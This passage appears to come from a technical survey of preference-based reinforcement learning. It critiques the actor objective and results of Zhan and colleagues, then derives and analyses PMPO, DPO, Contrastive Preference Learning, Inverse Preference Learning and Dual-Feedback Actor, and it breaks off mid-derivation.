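The larger difficulty is that $\theta$ belongs to the actor. In guided cost learning, the reward depends on the parameters that the gradient adjusts. In the method of Zhan and colleagues, the predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$ of a recorded action does not depend on the actor at all. Zhan and colleagues do not work through the consequences, but one can derive them from the formulas as printed. Since $\log(\exp(x)/\pi)=x-\log\pi$, the objective is

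$$L(\theta)=\sum_l\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^+}[x_l]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}[x_l]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l)\big]\Big\}.$$

For fixed data, the only part of $x_l$ that changes with $\theta$ is the entropy bonus. The gradient is therefore

$$\sum_l\Big\{\alpha\gamma^l\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^+}\big[\nabla H\big]-\alpha\gamma^l\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}\big[\nabla H\big]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l)\big]\Big\}.$$

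The reward drops out. The entropy terms make the policy more random in states from preferred segments and less random in states from non-preferred ones. The last term raises the probability of the non-preferred actions, which is the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues intended.

If all the data in the example come from one state at the same time step, the entropy terms cancel and only the imitation remains. For a softmax policy, the derivative of the average log-probability with respect to an action's score $z_a$ is the action's share of the non-preferred data minus its current probability. If each action makes up a third of the data, the derivatives are −0.17 for the best action, +0.03 for the middle one and +0.13 for the worst. Gradient ascent would shift probability from the best action to the worst.

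The gradient that Zhan and colleagues print leaves out the derivative of the denominator $\pi_\theta$, so it does not train the actor to imitate the losers. Finn, Christiano and colleagues also leave it out in their analysis of guided cost learning, where the denominator only corrects for how the samples were generated. The flaw in the printed gradient is that the remaining derivative, that of $x_i$, again contains only entropy. The reward now affects the weight of each losing step, but not which action the actor should choose. With one state and one time step, the weights sum to one, the two averages cancel, and the actor does not change.

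Drawing new non-preferred samples from the current policy would not rescue the objective. Changing $\theta$ would then also change which actions appear in the average, so the reward would matter. However, the average of $\log w$ over the policy's own actions is

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[x-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

the expected reward plus the entropy. In the example it is $0.30+1.03=1.33$. An entropy-regularised actor is supposed to increase this quantity, and the objective subtracts it. Guided cost learning has no such conflict because it trains the reward with one objective and the sampler with another. The reward update lowers the reward of the samples, and the sampler then looks for trajectories with a higher reward.

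Reversing the sign of the log-probability term would make losing actions less likely, but then the objective could grow without limit as their probabilities approach zero. PMPO, a later method, uses a KL penalty to prevent this.

### What a critic would add

The policy-gradient theorem lets an actor learn from a reward that doesn't depend on its parameters, because the factor $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ accounts for how they change the frequency of each action. Zhan and colleagues ran their experiments in the set-up of asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), of which A2C is the synchronous form. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its actor update as

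$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R_t-V_\phi(s_t)\big)+\beta\nabla H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

where $R_t$ combines several observed rewards with the critic's value for the state that follows them, and $\beta$ is the weight on entropy.

If the three rewards in the example are the returns of the three actions, the state value is $0.5\times1+0.3\times0+0.2\times(-1)=0.3$. The advantages are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. Multiplying each by the action's probability gives the expected derivatives with respect to the softmax scores: +0.35, −0.09 and −0.26. If we ignore the entropy bonus, this update makes the best action more likely and the other two less likely.

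Adding such a term to each of the two averages can reverse the intended update for non-preferred actions with negative advantages. A non-preferred action with an advantage of −1.3 contributes $-1.3\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which already lowers its probability. If the objective also subtracts the average over non-preferred data, the two minus signs cancel and the probability goes up. An algorithm can avoid this by taking the direction of the update from either the advantage or the outcome of the comparison, but not both.

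Zhan and colleagues trained a critic, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and they describe value updates that include entropy. Their code may well have used an advantage-weighted update like the one in A3C, but the printed objective does not include one. Their description also differs from a working implementation in other ways. The pseudocode tries every available action in each sampled state, which is impossible when actions are continuous torques. They call for an algorithm with off-policy updates, but *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016), which they cite for their set-up, notes that A3C has no replay memory. The experimental results are therefore evidence about the code, and only weak evidence about the objective with two averages.

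### Results on four simulated robots

The experiments used four locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah and a four-legged ant. Six copies of the environment ran in parallel, and the discount factor was 0.99. Zhan and colleagues compared several sources of labels. A person labelled either 175 or 345 clips at the start and six more per episode. The pre-trained discriminator labelled either 50 or 175 clips at the start and the same number again every 100 episodes. A synthetic evaluator, which judged by accumulated reward, followed the same schedule as the discriminator, with 175 clips. The table shows the final scores on the tasks' true reward.

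| Source of training signal | Swimmer | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 88 | 3,322 | 1,882 | 8 |
| Synthetic evaluator, 175 | 140 | 4,063 | 5,514 | 617 |
| Human, 175 | 107 | 1,462 | 1,158 | −128 |
| Human, 345 | 140 | 2,758 | 2,712 | 292 |
| Discriminator, 50 | 167 | 3,961 | 3,485 | 808 |
| Discriminator, 175 | 131 | 4,124 | 8,238 | 878 |
| Christiano and colleagues | 100 | 3,900 | 5,600 | −100 |

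The results for the human conditions are averages over three runs, and the other new results are averages over six. With 175 initial labels per round, the discriminator led to higher scores than the 2017 method on all four tasks, though the improvement on the hopper was only 6%.

The agent trained on the true reward is a weak baseline. On the cheetah task it scored 1,882, about a third of what the table gives for the 2017 method, which had no access to the true reward. A learned reward can be easier to optimise than the true one, as Christiano and colleagues suspected, but a more than fourfold advantage on this task suggests that the baseline agent had not learned it properly. One possible reason is that Zhan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent. Mnih and colleagues found on a subset of Atari games that gradient descent with momentum was considerably less robust than a version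 of RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight.

The discriminator also did better than the human answers it learned from, which is odd. Even the version with 50 labels per round beat the human condition with 345 initial labels on every task. Zhan and colleagues suggest that human mistakes explain the poor results with 175 human labels, and a classifier could have smoothed out some of these mistakes. But human mistakes can't explain why the discriminator with 175 labels also beat the synthetic evaluator by about half on the cheetah task, since the synthetic evaluator was meant to reflect the reward exactly. Large differences between runs could explain this, as could differences in how the reward model learns from hard and soft labels.

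Comparisons with the 2017 scores are also difficult because Christiano and colleagues had changed the simulated tasks. They removed the penalty for large torques, because people can't see torques in a video, and they penalised falls instead of ending the episode. Unless both groups made the same changes, their scores are not on the same scale.

The table also doesn't show what the actor's objective contributed. A fair test would involve training two actors on the same learned reward, one with the new objective and one with a standard entropy-regularised loss. The table doesn't include this comparison.

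### How much human time the method saved

Zhan and colleagues report that their method reduced human time by 84% compared with the 2017 method, and by about 99.8% overall. For the 84% figure, they compare their method's 0.08 to 0.83 hours with the 0.5 to 5 hours that Christiano and colleagues gave for their experiments.

However, the 2017 range covers Atari games as well as robots, and Zhan and colleagues did not test Atari games. The upper end of the range comes from the 5,500 comparisons used for each Atari game. The robot tasks used 700 human comparisons, which would take about 58 minutes at five seconds each. A saving of 84% would leave about nine minutes, enough for roughly 110 comparisons. It is hard to check whether the method needed more, because the 50 and 175 in the names of the conditions are numbers of answers from the discriminator, and Zhan and colleagues do not include the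 number of human answers used to pre-train it in their list of settings.

The assumption of five seconds per answer is also optimistic. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that evaluators took three to five seconds per answer for clips of one to two seconds, and that for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The clips in the newer study lasted five seconds, so an evaluator who watched two side by side to the end would have had no time left to decide.

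Zhan and colleagues give no calculation for the 99.8% figure. In a separate analysis of the hopper, they estimate that people supplied about 1% of the labels and that the discriminator saved 17.5 hours of work. At five seconds per answer, this is 12,600 comparisons, 18 times as many as the 2017 method used for a robot task. The saving is relative to having a person answer every question that the discriminator answered, which nobody had proposed. The 99.8% could come from taking 1% of the 16% that remains after the first saving, which leaves 0.16%. If so, it combines savings measured against two different baselines.

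The same analysis is the most direct evidence that the discriminator worked. Zhan and colleagues tested its predictions on newly generated hopper trajectories and found that they stayed highly accurate throughout training. The version with 175 labels per round needed one update with fresh human answers, at episode 77, and the version with 50 needed two, at episodes 90 and 182. The test compared the predictions with the synthetic evaluator's judgments, so it measured agreement with the simulator's reward on one task, where human preferences are simple and well defined.

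## PMPO: weighting preferred and non-preferred samples under a KL penalty

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, derived an objective that makes preferred actions more likely and non-preferred ones less likely, with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference. They called the method preference-based MPO (PMPO) and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025 under a new title. In each state, the actor maximises

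$$J(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal D^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal D^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The sets $\mathcal D^+$ and $\mathcal D^-$ contain preferred and non-preferred actions, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier version of the policy or a pre-trained model. Zhan and colleagues had averaged rewards over the two sets, which gave the actor nothing useful to adjust. PMPO averages log-probabilities, which the actor controls directly.

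### The parent method

PMPO is derived from maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an actor-critic method for ordinary rewards. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the agent succeeded and infers which actions it probably took, instead of asking which actions will maximise reward.

MPO trains a critic $Q$ on stored trajectories, using truncated importance weights to correct for the older policies that produced them. It then draws several actions from the current policy in each stored state, weights each one by $\exp(Q/\eta)$ as in AC-REPS, and fits the actor by weighted maximum likelihood. Because MPO reweights only the actions within a state, rather than states and actions jointly as AC-REPS does, it can score many actions per state without further interaction with the environment. Unlike AC-REPS, MPO also limits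 $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$ while fitting the actor. This divergence is large when the new policy assigns very little probability to actions that were likely under the old one, so the limit slows the loss of entropy.

On a set of simulated control tasks, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it took about 70,000 trajectories to do as well as PPO did after roughly a million.

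The exponential weights require numeric values. If actions are only labeled good or bad, the weights become 1 and 0, so the bad actions have no effect on the fit. PMPO is meant to learn from the bad actions as well.

### Deriving the objective

Consider a single state, and let $p(+\mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ counts as preferred there. The aim is to maximise the policy's overall chance of a preferred action, $p_\pi(+)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,p(+\mid a)$. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique from statistics, replaces this goal with a lower bound that is easier to work with. By Jensen's inequality, any distribution $q$ over actions satisfies

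$$\log p_\pi(+)\;\ge\;\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)\,p(+\mid a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first step of EM chooses $q$ so that the two sides are equal when $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By Bayes' rule, the right choice is

$$q^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,p(+\mid a)}{Z^+},\qquad Z^+=\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,p(+\mid b).$$

The second step holds $q^*$ fixed and maximises $\sum_a q^*(a)\log\pi(a)$ over policies $\pi$. The two sides of the bound were equal at the reference policy, so any policy that raises the bound is also more likely to produce a preferred action. Suppose the reference policy takes two actions equally often, and evaluators prefer them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The reference policy succeeds half the time, while the new policy is $q^*$, which takes the actions 80% and 20% of the time and succeeds with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

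Sampling actions from the reference policy and keeping only the preferred ones gives samples from $q^*$. The average log-probability of these samples therefore estimates the quantity to maximise, and is the first term of PMPO.

To obtain the other terms, replace $p(+\mid a)$ with $1-p(-\mid a)$:

$$\sum_a q^*(a)\log\pi(a)=\frac1{Z^+}\Big[\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\pi(a)-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,p(-\mid a)\log\pi(a)\Big].$$

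The first sum in the brackets is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. The second is the average log-probability of the non-preferred actions times $Z^-=1-Z^+$, the share of samples that are non-preferred. Dropping the constant and a positive factor leaves

$$-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal D^-}\big[\log\pi(a)\big]-\frac1{Z^-}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The KL term is thus part of the original goal, rewritten in terms of failures. In the example, $Z^-$ is 0.5, so the KL term has a weight of 2. The two actions make up 20% and 80% of the non-preferred data, and the optimal policy again takes them 80% and 20% of the time. With an exact KL term and unlimited samples, failures alone lead to the same policy as successes alone.

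PMPO takes a weighted sum of the two forms and replaces $1/Z^-$, which varies from state to state, with a constant $\beta$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the formula at the start of this section in their main text. In their appendix, they put $\beta$ inside the factor $(1-\alpha)$ and print the KL term with the opposite sign. That sign is presumably a mistake, since it would reward the policy for diverging from the reference.

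### Labels without partners

PMPO averages over preferred and non-preferred samples separately, so a state can have three preferred actions and no non-preferred ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for language models, cannot use such data because it puts the policy's log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss, which requires a winner and a loser for the same prompt.

Averaging the two sets separately also keeps the larger one from dominating. If $\alpha=0.5$ and there are 900 preferred and 100 non-preferred samples, each non-preferred sample counts nine times as much as each preferred one.

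Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also learns from unpaired labels, but it limits the push against bad examples by passing the log-ratio between the policy and the reference through a logistic function (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025). Once a bad response is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, the function is nearly flat, and lowering the probability further gains almost nothing. In PMPO the gain from lowering the probability never levels off, so the KL term has to outweigh it.

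Unpaired labels still need a standard of comparison that depends on the state. If an evaluator marks every action in a difficult state as bad because the task usually fails from there, the non-preferred actions have the same distribution as the reference policy's actions. The optimum of the objective in that state is then the reference policy, so the actor learns nothing from the labels about which action is best.

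### How large β has to be

Write $d^+$ and $d^-$ for the distributions of preferred and non-preferred actions. Apart from a constant, the whole objective is

$$\sum_a c(a)\log\pi(a),\qquad c(a)=\alpha\,d^+(a)-(1-\alpha)\,d^-(a)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a).$$

If no $c(a)$ is negative and at least one is positive, the best policy is proportional to $c$:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{c(a)}{\beta+2\alpha-1}.$$

If some $c(a)$ is negative, the objective grows without limit as that action's probability approaches zero, so there is no finite solution. The table shows the preferred action's probability at the optimum for two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, one always preferred and the other never.

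| $\beta$ | Both kinds, $\alpha=0.5$ | Preferred only, $\alpha=1$ | Non-preferred only, $\alpha=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | no finite solution |
| 0.5 | no finite solution | 0.83 | no finite solution |
| 0 | no finite solution | 1 | no finite solution |

With both preferred and non-preferred samples, the policy collapses onto the preferred action at $\beta=1$ or below. This looks harmless with two actions and correct labels. But with thousands of possible actions, rejecting one doesn't determine where its probability should go. The KL term addresses this by keeping the other actions in roughly their old proportions. Without it, the probability can end up on actions that nobody has tried.

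For an action that is always non-preferred, $c(a)$ is non-negative only if

$$\beta\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{Z^-}.$$

Abdolmaleki and colleagues state a weaker condition, $\beta>1-\alpha$. Their conference poster, *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, gives $\beta\ge1$ for learning from negative feedback alone. These limits are exact only when every sample is non-preferred. Learning from negative feedback alone requires $\beta\ge2$ when half the samples are non-preferred and $\beta\ge10$ when one in ten is. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the KL weight should be higher in states with few failures, but the algorithm uses a constant for simplicity.

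A Gaussian policy behaves somewhat differently because it cannot remove one action without changing the probabilities of nearby actions. For example, suppose the action is one-dimensional, the reference is a standard normal, and larger actions are always better. If four actions are drawn and the top two count as preferred, the preferred actions lie on average 0.66 above the reference mean and the others 0.66 below it. The best Gaussian has a mean of $0.66/W$ and a variance of $1-(0.66/W)^2$, where $W=\beta+2\alpha-1$. The variance is positive only if $W$ exceeds 0.66, so $\beta$ must exceed 0.66 with both kinds of data and 1.66 with non-preferred data alone. With preferred data alone, any $\beta\ge 0$ works.

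This fits fairly well with what Abdolmaleki and colleagues found when they tried $\beta=0$, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on simulated control tasks. With both kinds of data, the best performance across all tasks required $\beta$ above 0.5. With non-preferred data alone, $\beta$ had to be above 1, and with preferred data alone it hardly mattered. Training can sometimes succeed slightly below the calculated limit because the algorithm keeps replacing the reference policy with a newer one.

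The direction of the KL term also matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ grows to infinity as the policy's probability for an action that the reference uses approaches zero, so it can balance the negative term. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, stays finite. With two actions and a uniform reference, it never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, so no value of $\beta$ would prevent the collapse.

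### A critic that supplies the labels

In the control experiments, the algorithm derived preferences from a learned $Q(s,a)$ rather than from human comparisons. As in MPO, a network learned $Q$ from the task's reward. For each state in a batch, the algorithm sampled four actions from the reference policy. The two with the highest $Q$ values went into the preferred set and the other two into the non-preferred set, so $Z^-$ was always one half.

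The critic estimates the return under an ordinary reward, and the actor uses only the ranking of the sampled actions. Suppose the critic assigns four actions values of 13, 12, 11 and 10. With a temperature of $\eta=1$, MPO would give them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the values are 10.3, 10.2, 10.1 and 10.0, the weights are 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, and the policy barely changes. PMPO makes the same update in both cases. The designer therefore doesn't have to match $\eta$ to the scale of the reward, but when the actions are almost equally good, small errors in the critic can determine which ones are labeled preferred.

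PMPO also does not use the critic's gradient, which SAC follows to find better actions. The actor can only learn from actions sampled from the reference policy, but it is less likely to move toward actions far from the data whose values the critic overestimates. To use PMPO with human comparisons, one could train the critic on a reward model's output, as PEBBLE does.

### Experiments from toy functions to language models

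The simplest tests had no states. A policy proposed four points at a time and had to find the optimum of functions such as Rosenbrock's, which has a long curved valley. The reference was a copy of the policy that the algorithm refreshed every 100 steps. PMPO learned from the better two points, the worse two, or all four. With only the worse two, the policy reached the optimum by repeatedly moving away from them. DPO, using the best and worst points, performed about as well as PMPO with all four.

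On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a simulated humanoid stand, walk and run, PMPO matched or outperformed MPO. It performed well even with non-preferred actions alone, provided $\beta$ was large enough. DPO also worked well with each action dimension divided into bins. With a Gaussian policy, DPO needed a very strong regularisation weight of 20, learned slowly and produced worse policies. PMPO gave similar results when it used only the best and worst of the four samples, so its advantage did not come from using more samples.

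The clearest evidence for the value of failures comes from a simulated robot arm that stacks coloured blocks using camera images. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on 140,000 recorded episodes. In the first 40,000, they labelled each action as preferred if its estimated advantage was positive and non-preferred if it was negative. Each state had only one recorded action, so there were no pairs. They also didn't have the action probabilities of the policy that produced the recordings, so they estimated the KL term by behaviour cloning. Its objective, the log-probability of the recorded actions, equals the negative KL divergence up to a constant.

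| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on all episodes | 24 |
| Preferred actions and behaviour cloning | 26 |
| Preferred actions only | 27 |
| Non-preferred actions and behaviour cloning | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Behaviour cloning copied the bad episodes along with the good ones, and the early episodes contained too few good actions to learn from alone. The negative term removed the bad actions, whereas adding weight to the good ones did not. The team built the dataset to make this effect strong and cautioned that it might be smaller in more natural settings.

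Abdolmaleki and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to human comparisons ranked them, with the top two counted as preferred. They needed no critic because the reward model scored complete responses. The model learned faster from preferred and non-preferred responses together than from either alone, and about as well as with DPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to the original's, though the fine-tuned model's win rate fell somewhat late in training. They attribute the drop to the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, which ranking responses by the same scores cannot prevent.

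For a language model, computing the KL term exactly would require summing over all possible responses. The team instead sampled a response from the reference model and computed the divergence exactly at each position, over the whole vocabulary. This estimate is correct on average. They say the main limitation of learning from failures is that it needs an accurate KL estimate.

### Later uses of positive and negative averages

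*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) uses a version of PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network that predicts how the screen will change after each action, from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It then practises inside this model without interacting with the real game. A reward model predicts rewards and a critic predicts returns. Steps with a non-negative advantage go into the positive set and the rest into the negative set. The agent learns 20 tasks at once, and because the method uses only the sign of the advantage, the designers don't have to put the returns from different tasks on a common scale.

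Dreamer 4 sets $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$, and reverses the KL term to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})$ so that the policy stays within the range of reasonable behaviour. On a fixed dataset, the resulting loss has no finite optimum for any $\beta$. Training probably avoids collapse because the agent keeps generating new data with its current policy. An action that has become unlikely rarely appears in the negative set, so the loss stops lowering its probability.

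Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test games and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from a pre-trained vision-language model and imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11% of its games. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own policy before the practice phase. These comparisons show the benefit of practising in the world model, but not whether PMPO trains the actor better than other methods would.

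In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) later tested negative feedback alone by training language models on only their wrong answers to mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of problems in the MATH benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after training with GRPO, a critic-free method that uses both right and wrong answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on right answers alone improved its first attempts but made its answers less varied. With more than eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

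A loss that lowers the probability of a wrong token, instead of its log-probability, has almost no further effect on the scores of tokens that are already unlikely, even without a KL term. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's score is 0.99, while the derivative of the probability is about 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by where the probability taken from wrong answers goes, which is to alternatives that were already likely under the model. If so, negative-only training should fail when the model has no good alternatives. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this prediction. Negative-only training worked in domains where the model was already strong, but positive-only training did consistently better on logic tasks where the model was weak. PMPO with $\alpha=0$ should have the same limitation, because its solution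 is the reference policy with the bad actions made less likely or removed.

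## Dual-Feedback Actor: comparisons applied directly to the policy's probabilities

PMPO's control experiments needed a critic to identify good actions. Under entropy regularisation, the optimal policy already provides this information, because the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to its advantage. An algorithm can therefore fit comparisons by adjusting the policy's probabilities directly. Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) does this with comparisons from either people or a critic. DFA uses the same identity as Contrastive Preference Learning, which needs neither a reward model nor a critic. A related method, Inverse Preference Learning, drops the reward model but keeps the critic.

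### Log-probabilities as advantages

For a single state, the entropy-regularised optimum is a softmax over the action values divided by $\lambda$, the weight on entropy. (SAC calls this weight $\alpha$, but DFA uses $\alpha$ for something else.) The same holds in a task with many steps if $Q^*$ counts future entropy as well as future reward. Define the soft value of a state as

$$V^*(s)=\lambda\log\sum_b\exp\big(Q^*(s,b)/\lambda\big).$$

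The denominator of the softmax is then $\exp(V^*(s)/\lambda)$, so $\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a).$$

Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, and $\lambda=0.5$. The soft value is 1.06, the advantages are −0.06 and −1.06, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Even the better action has a negative advantage because the soft value includes a bonus for choosing at random.

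One could fit a separate network to the advantages, but $\exp(A/\lambda)$ would have to sum to one over the actions in every state, which is hard to enforce when actions are continuous. A policy network satisfies this condition automatically.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, put the identity into the regret model of Knox and colleagues, where people compare segments by their summed optimal advantages. Replacing each advantage with a log-probability gives the CPL loss,

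$$L_{\text{CPL}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\log\sigma\Big(\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, with the policy replacing the reward model. Training is ordinary supervised learning on recorded segments, without bootstrapping or importance weights.

With unlimited comparisons from evaluators who follow the regret model, the loss recovers the optimal policy. When two segments differ only in their last action, the terms for earlier steps cancel, so the share of evaluators who prefer each segment fixes the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, these ratios determine the policy. The same constraint removes a weakness of reward models, in which adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any prediction.

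With limited data, the solution is not unique. Hejna and colleagues give the example of one state with three actions, where evaluators have compared only the first two and each won equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss, although the second policy usually takes the third action, which nobody has judged. If the first action had won every comparison, the loss would keep falling as the probability of the second action approached zero.

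To handle untested actions, they multiply the losing segment's sum by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the first policy has an average loss of 0.88 and the second has 1.43, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

The team tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using segments of 64 steps from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then uses it to train a critic and a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method for fixed datasets. With 10,000 comparisons and precise measurements of the state, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same number of comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5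 hours for P-IQL.

The labels in these tests came from the estimated advantages of a fully trained SAC agent, so the simulated evaluator judged by regret, as CPL assumes. Results with real people were mixed across four locomotion datasets with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopper dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walker dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect the walker result was poor because the only evaluator followed rules planned in advance. They also trained a classifier on the human answers to label many more pairs, much as Zhan and colleagues did with their discriminator.

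*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticizes the regret model for treating every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. If a segment is worse because a weaker policy produced it, the learner may attribute the difference to chance in the environment. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each segment and including this in the regret.

### DPO as the one-step case

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, follows from the same substitution. The prompt $x$ is the state and a complete response $y$ is a single action. A KL penalty towards a reference model replaces the entropy bonus, so the advantage becomes $\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and the loss is

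$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels in the comparison, and it makes no difference whether evaluators judge by reward or by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* states more generally that the reward and regret models agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states.

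Even with the reference model, if $y^+$ wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of $y^-$ approaches zero. This helps explain why DPO tends to produce policies with little variety.

Applying the DPO formula to every step of a segment gives a KL-regularised version of CPL, with a reference policy learned by behaviour cloning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this version. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses regret with a KL penalty. It argues that regret is closer to how people judge even in text generation, where transitions are deterministic and learners therefore cannot confuse a weak policy with bad luck.

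### Keeping the critic and dropping the reward model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, kept the assumption that people judge segments by total reward. Their method, IPL, fits comparisons with the critic itself. Ordinary methods compute $Q$ from a reward, but rearranging the same equation gives the reward that a critic implies:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

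For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so a separate reward model adds no information. IPL puts the corresponding reward $r_Q$ into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains $Q$ on the comparisons.

In the earlier example of a lunging robot, the critic's value for the lunge was 5.75 and the value of continuing was 5.0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the implied reward is $5.75-0.99\times5.0=0.8$. If fitting new comparisons requires a reward of −0.2 and the value of continuing stays the same, the loss lowers $Q$ to 4.75. Unlike in PEBBLE, there are no stored rewards to relabel.

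The algorithm alternates this step with an update of $V$ from recorded data. It then fits the actor by maximum likelihood, weighting each recorded action by $\exp((Q-V)/\lambda)$, as in AC-REPS. It also penalises the square of the implied rewards. Without this penalty, adding a constant to every reward would raise every $Q$ value without affecting the comparisons, so the values could grow without limit. Removing the penalty reduced the score on one hopper dataset from 74 to 10.

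Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with an IQL agent that used an ordinary reward model, on eight datasets with human comparisons. They count IPL as equal or better on six. Its average score was higher on two of these and up to about 3% lower on the other four. It was clearly behind on the remaining two, scoring 75 against 103 on one hopper dataset. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 instead of 8.2. IPL had modestly fewer parameters, about 279,000 instead of 348,000, because it kept the critic and value networks. Hejna and Sadigh name instability as a core limitation, since the implied reward and the policy both change throughout training.

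### The losses of Dual-Feedback Actor

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, start from two actions in the same state. Let $\rho=\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)/\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)$ be the ratio of their probabilities under the policy. DFA models the probability that an evaluator prefers $a^+$ as

$$P_\theta=\frac{\rho^\alpha}{1+\rho^\alpha}=\sigma(\alpha\log\rho),$$

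and minimises the average of $-\log P_\theta$ over the comparisons. This is the CPL loss for segments of one step, or the DPO loss with a uniform reference. Khorasani and colleagues note that Soft Preference Optimization, a method for language models, uses the same loss together with a KL penalty.

For whole trajectories, they replace the probability of an action with the product $\pi_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

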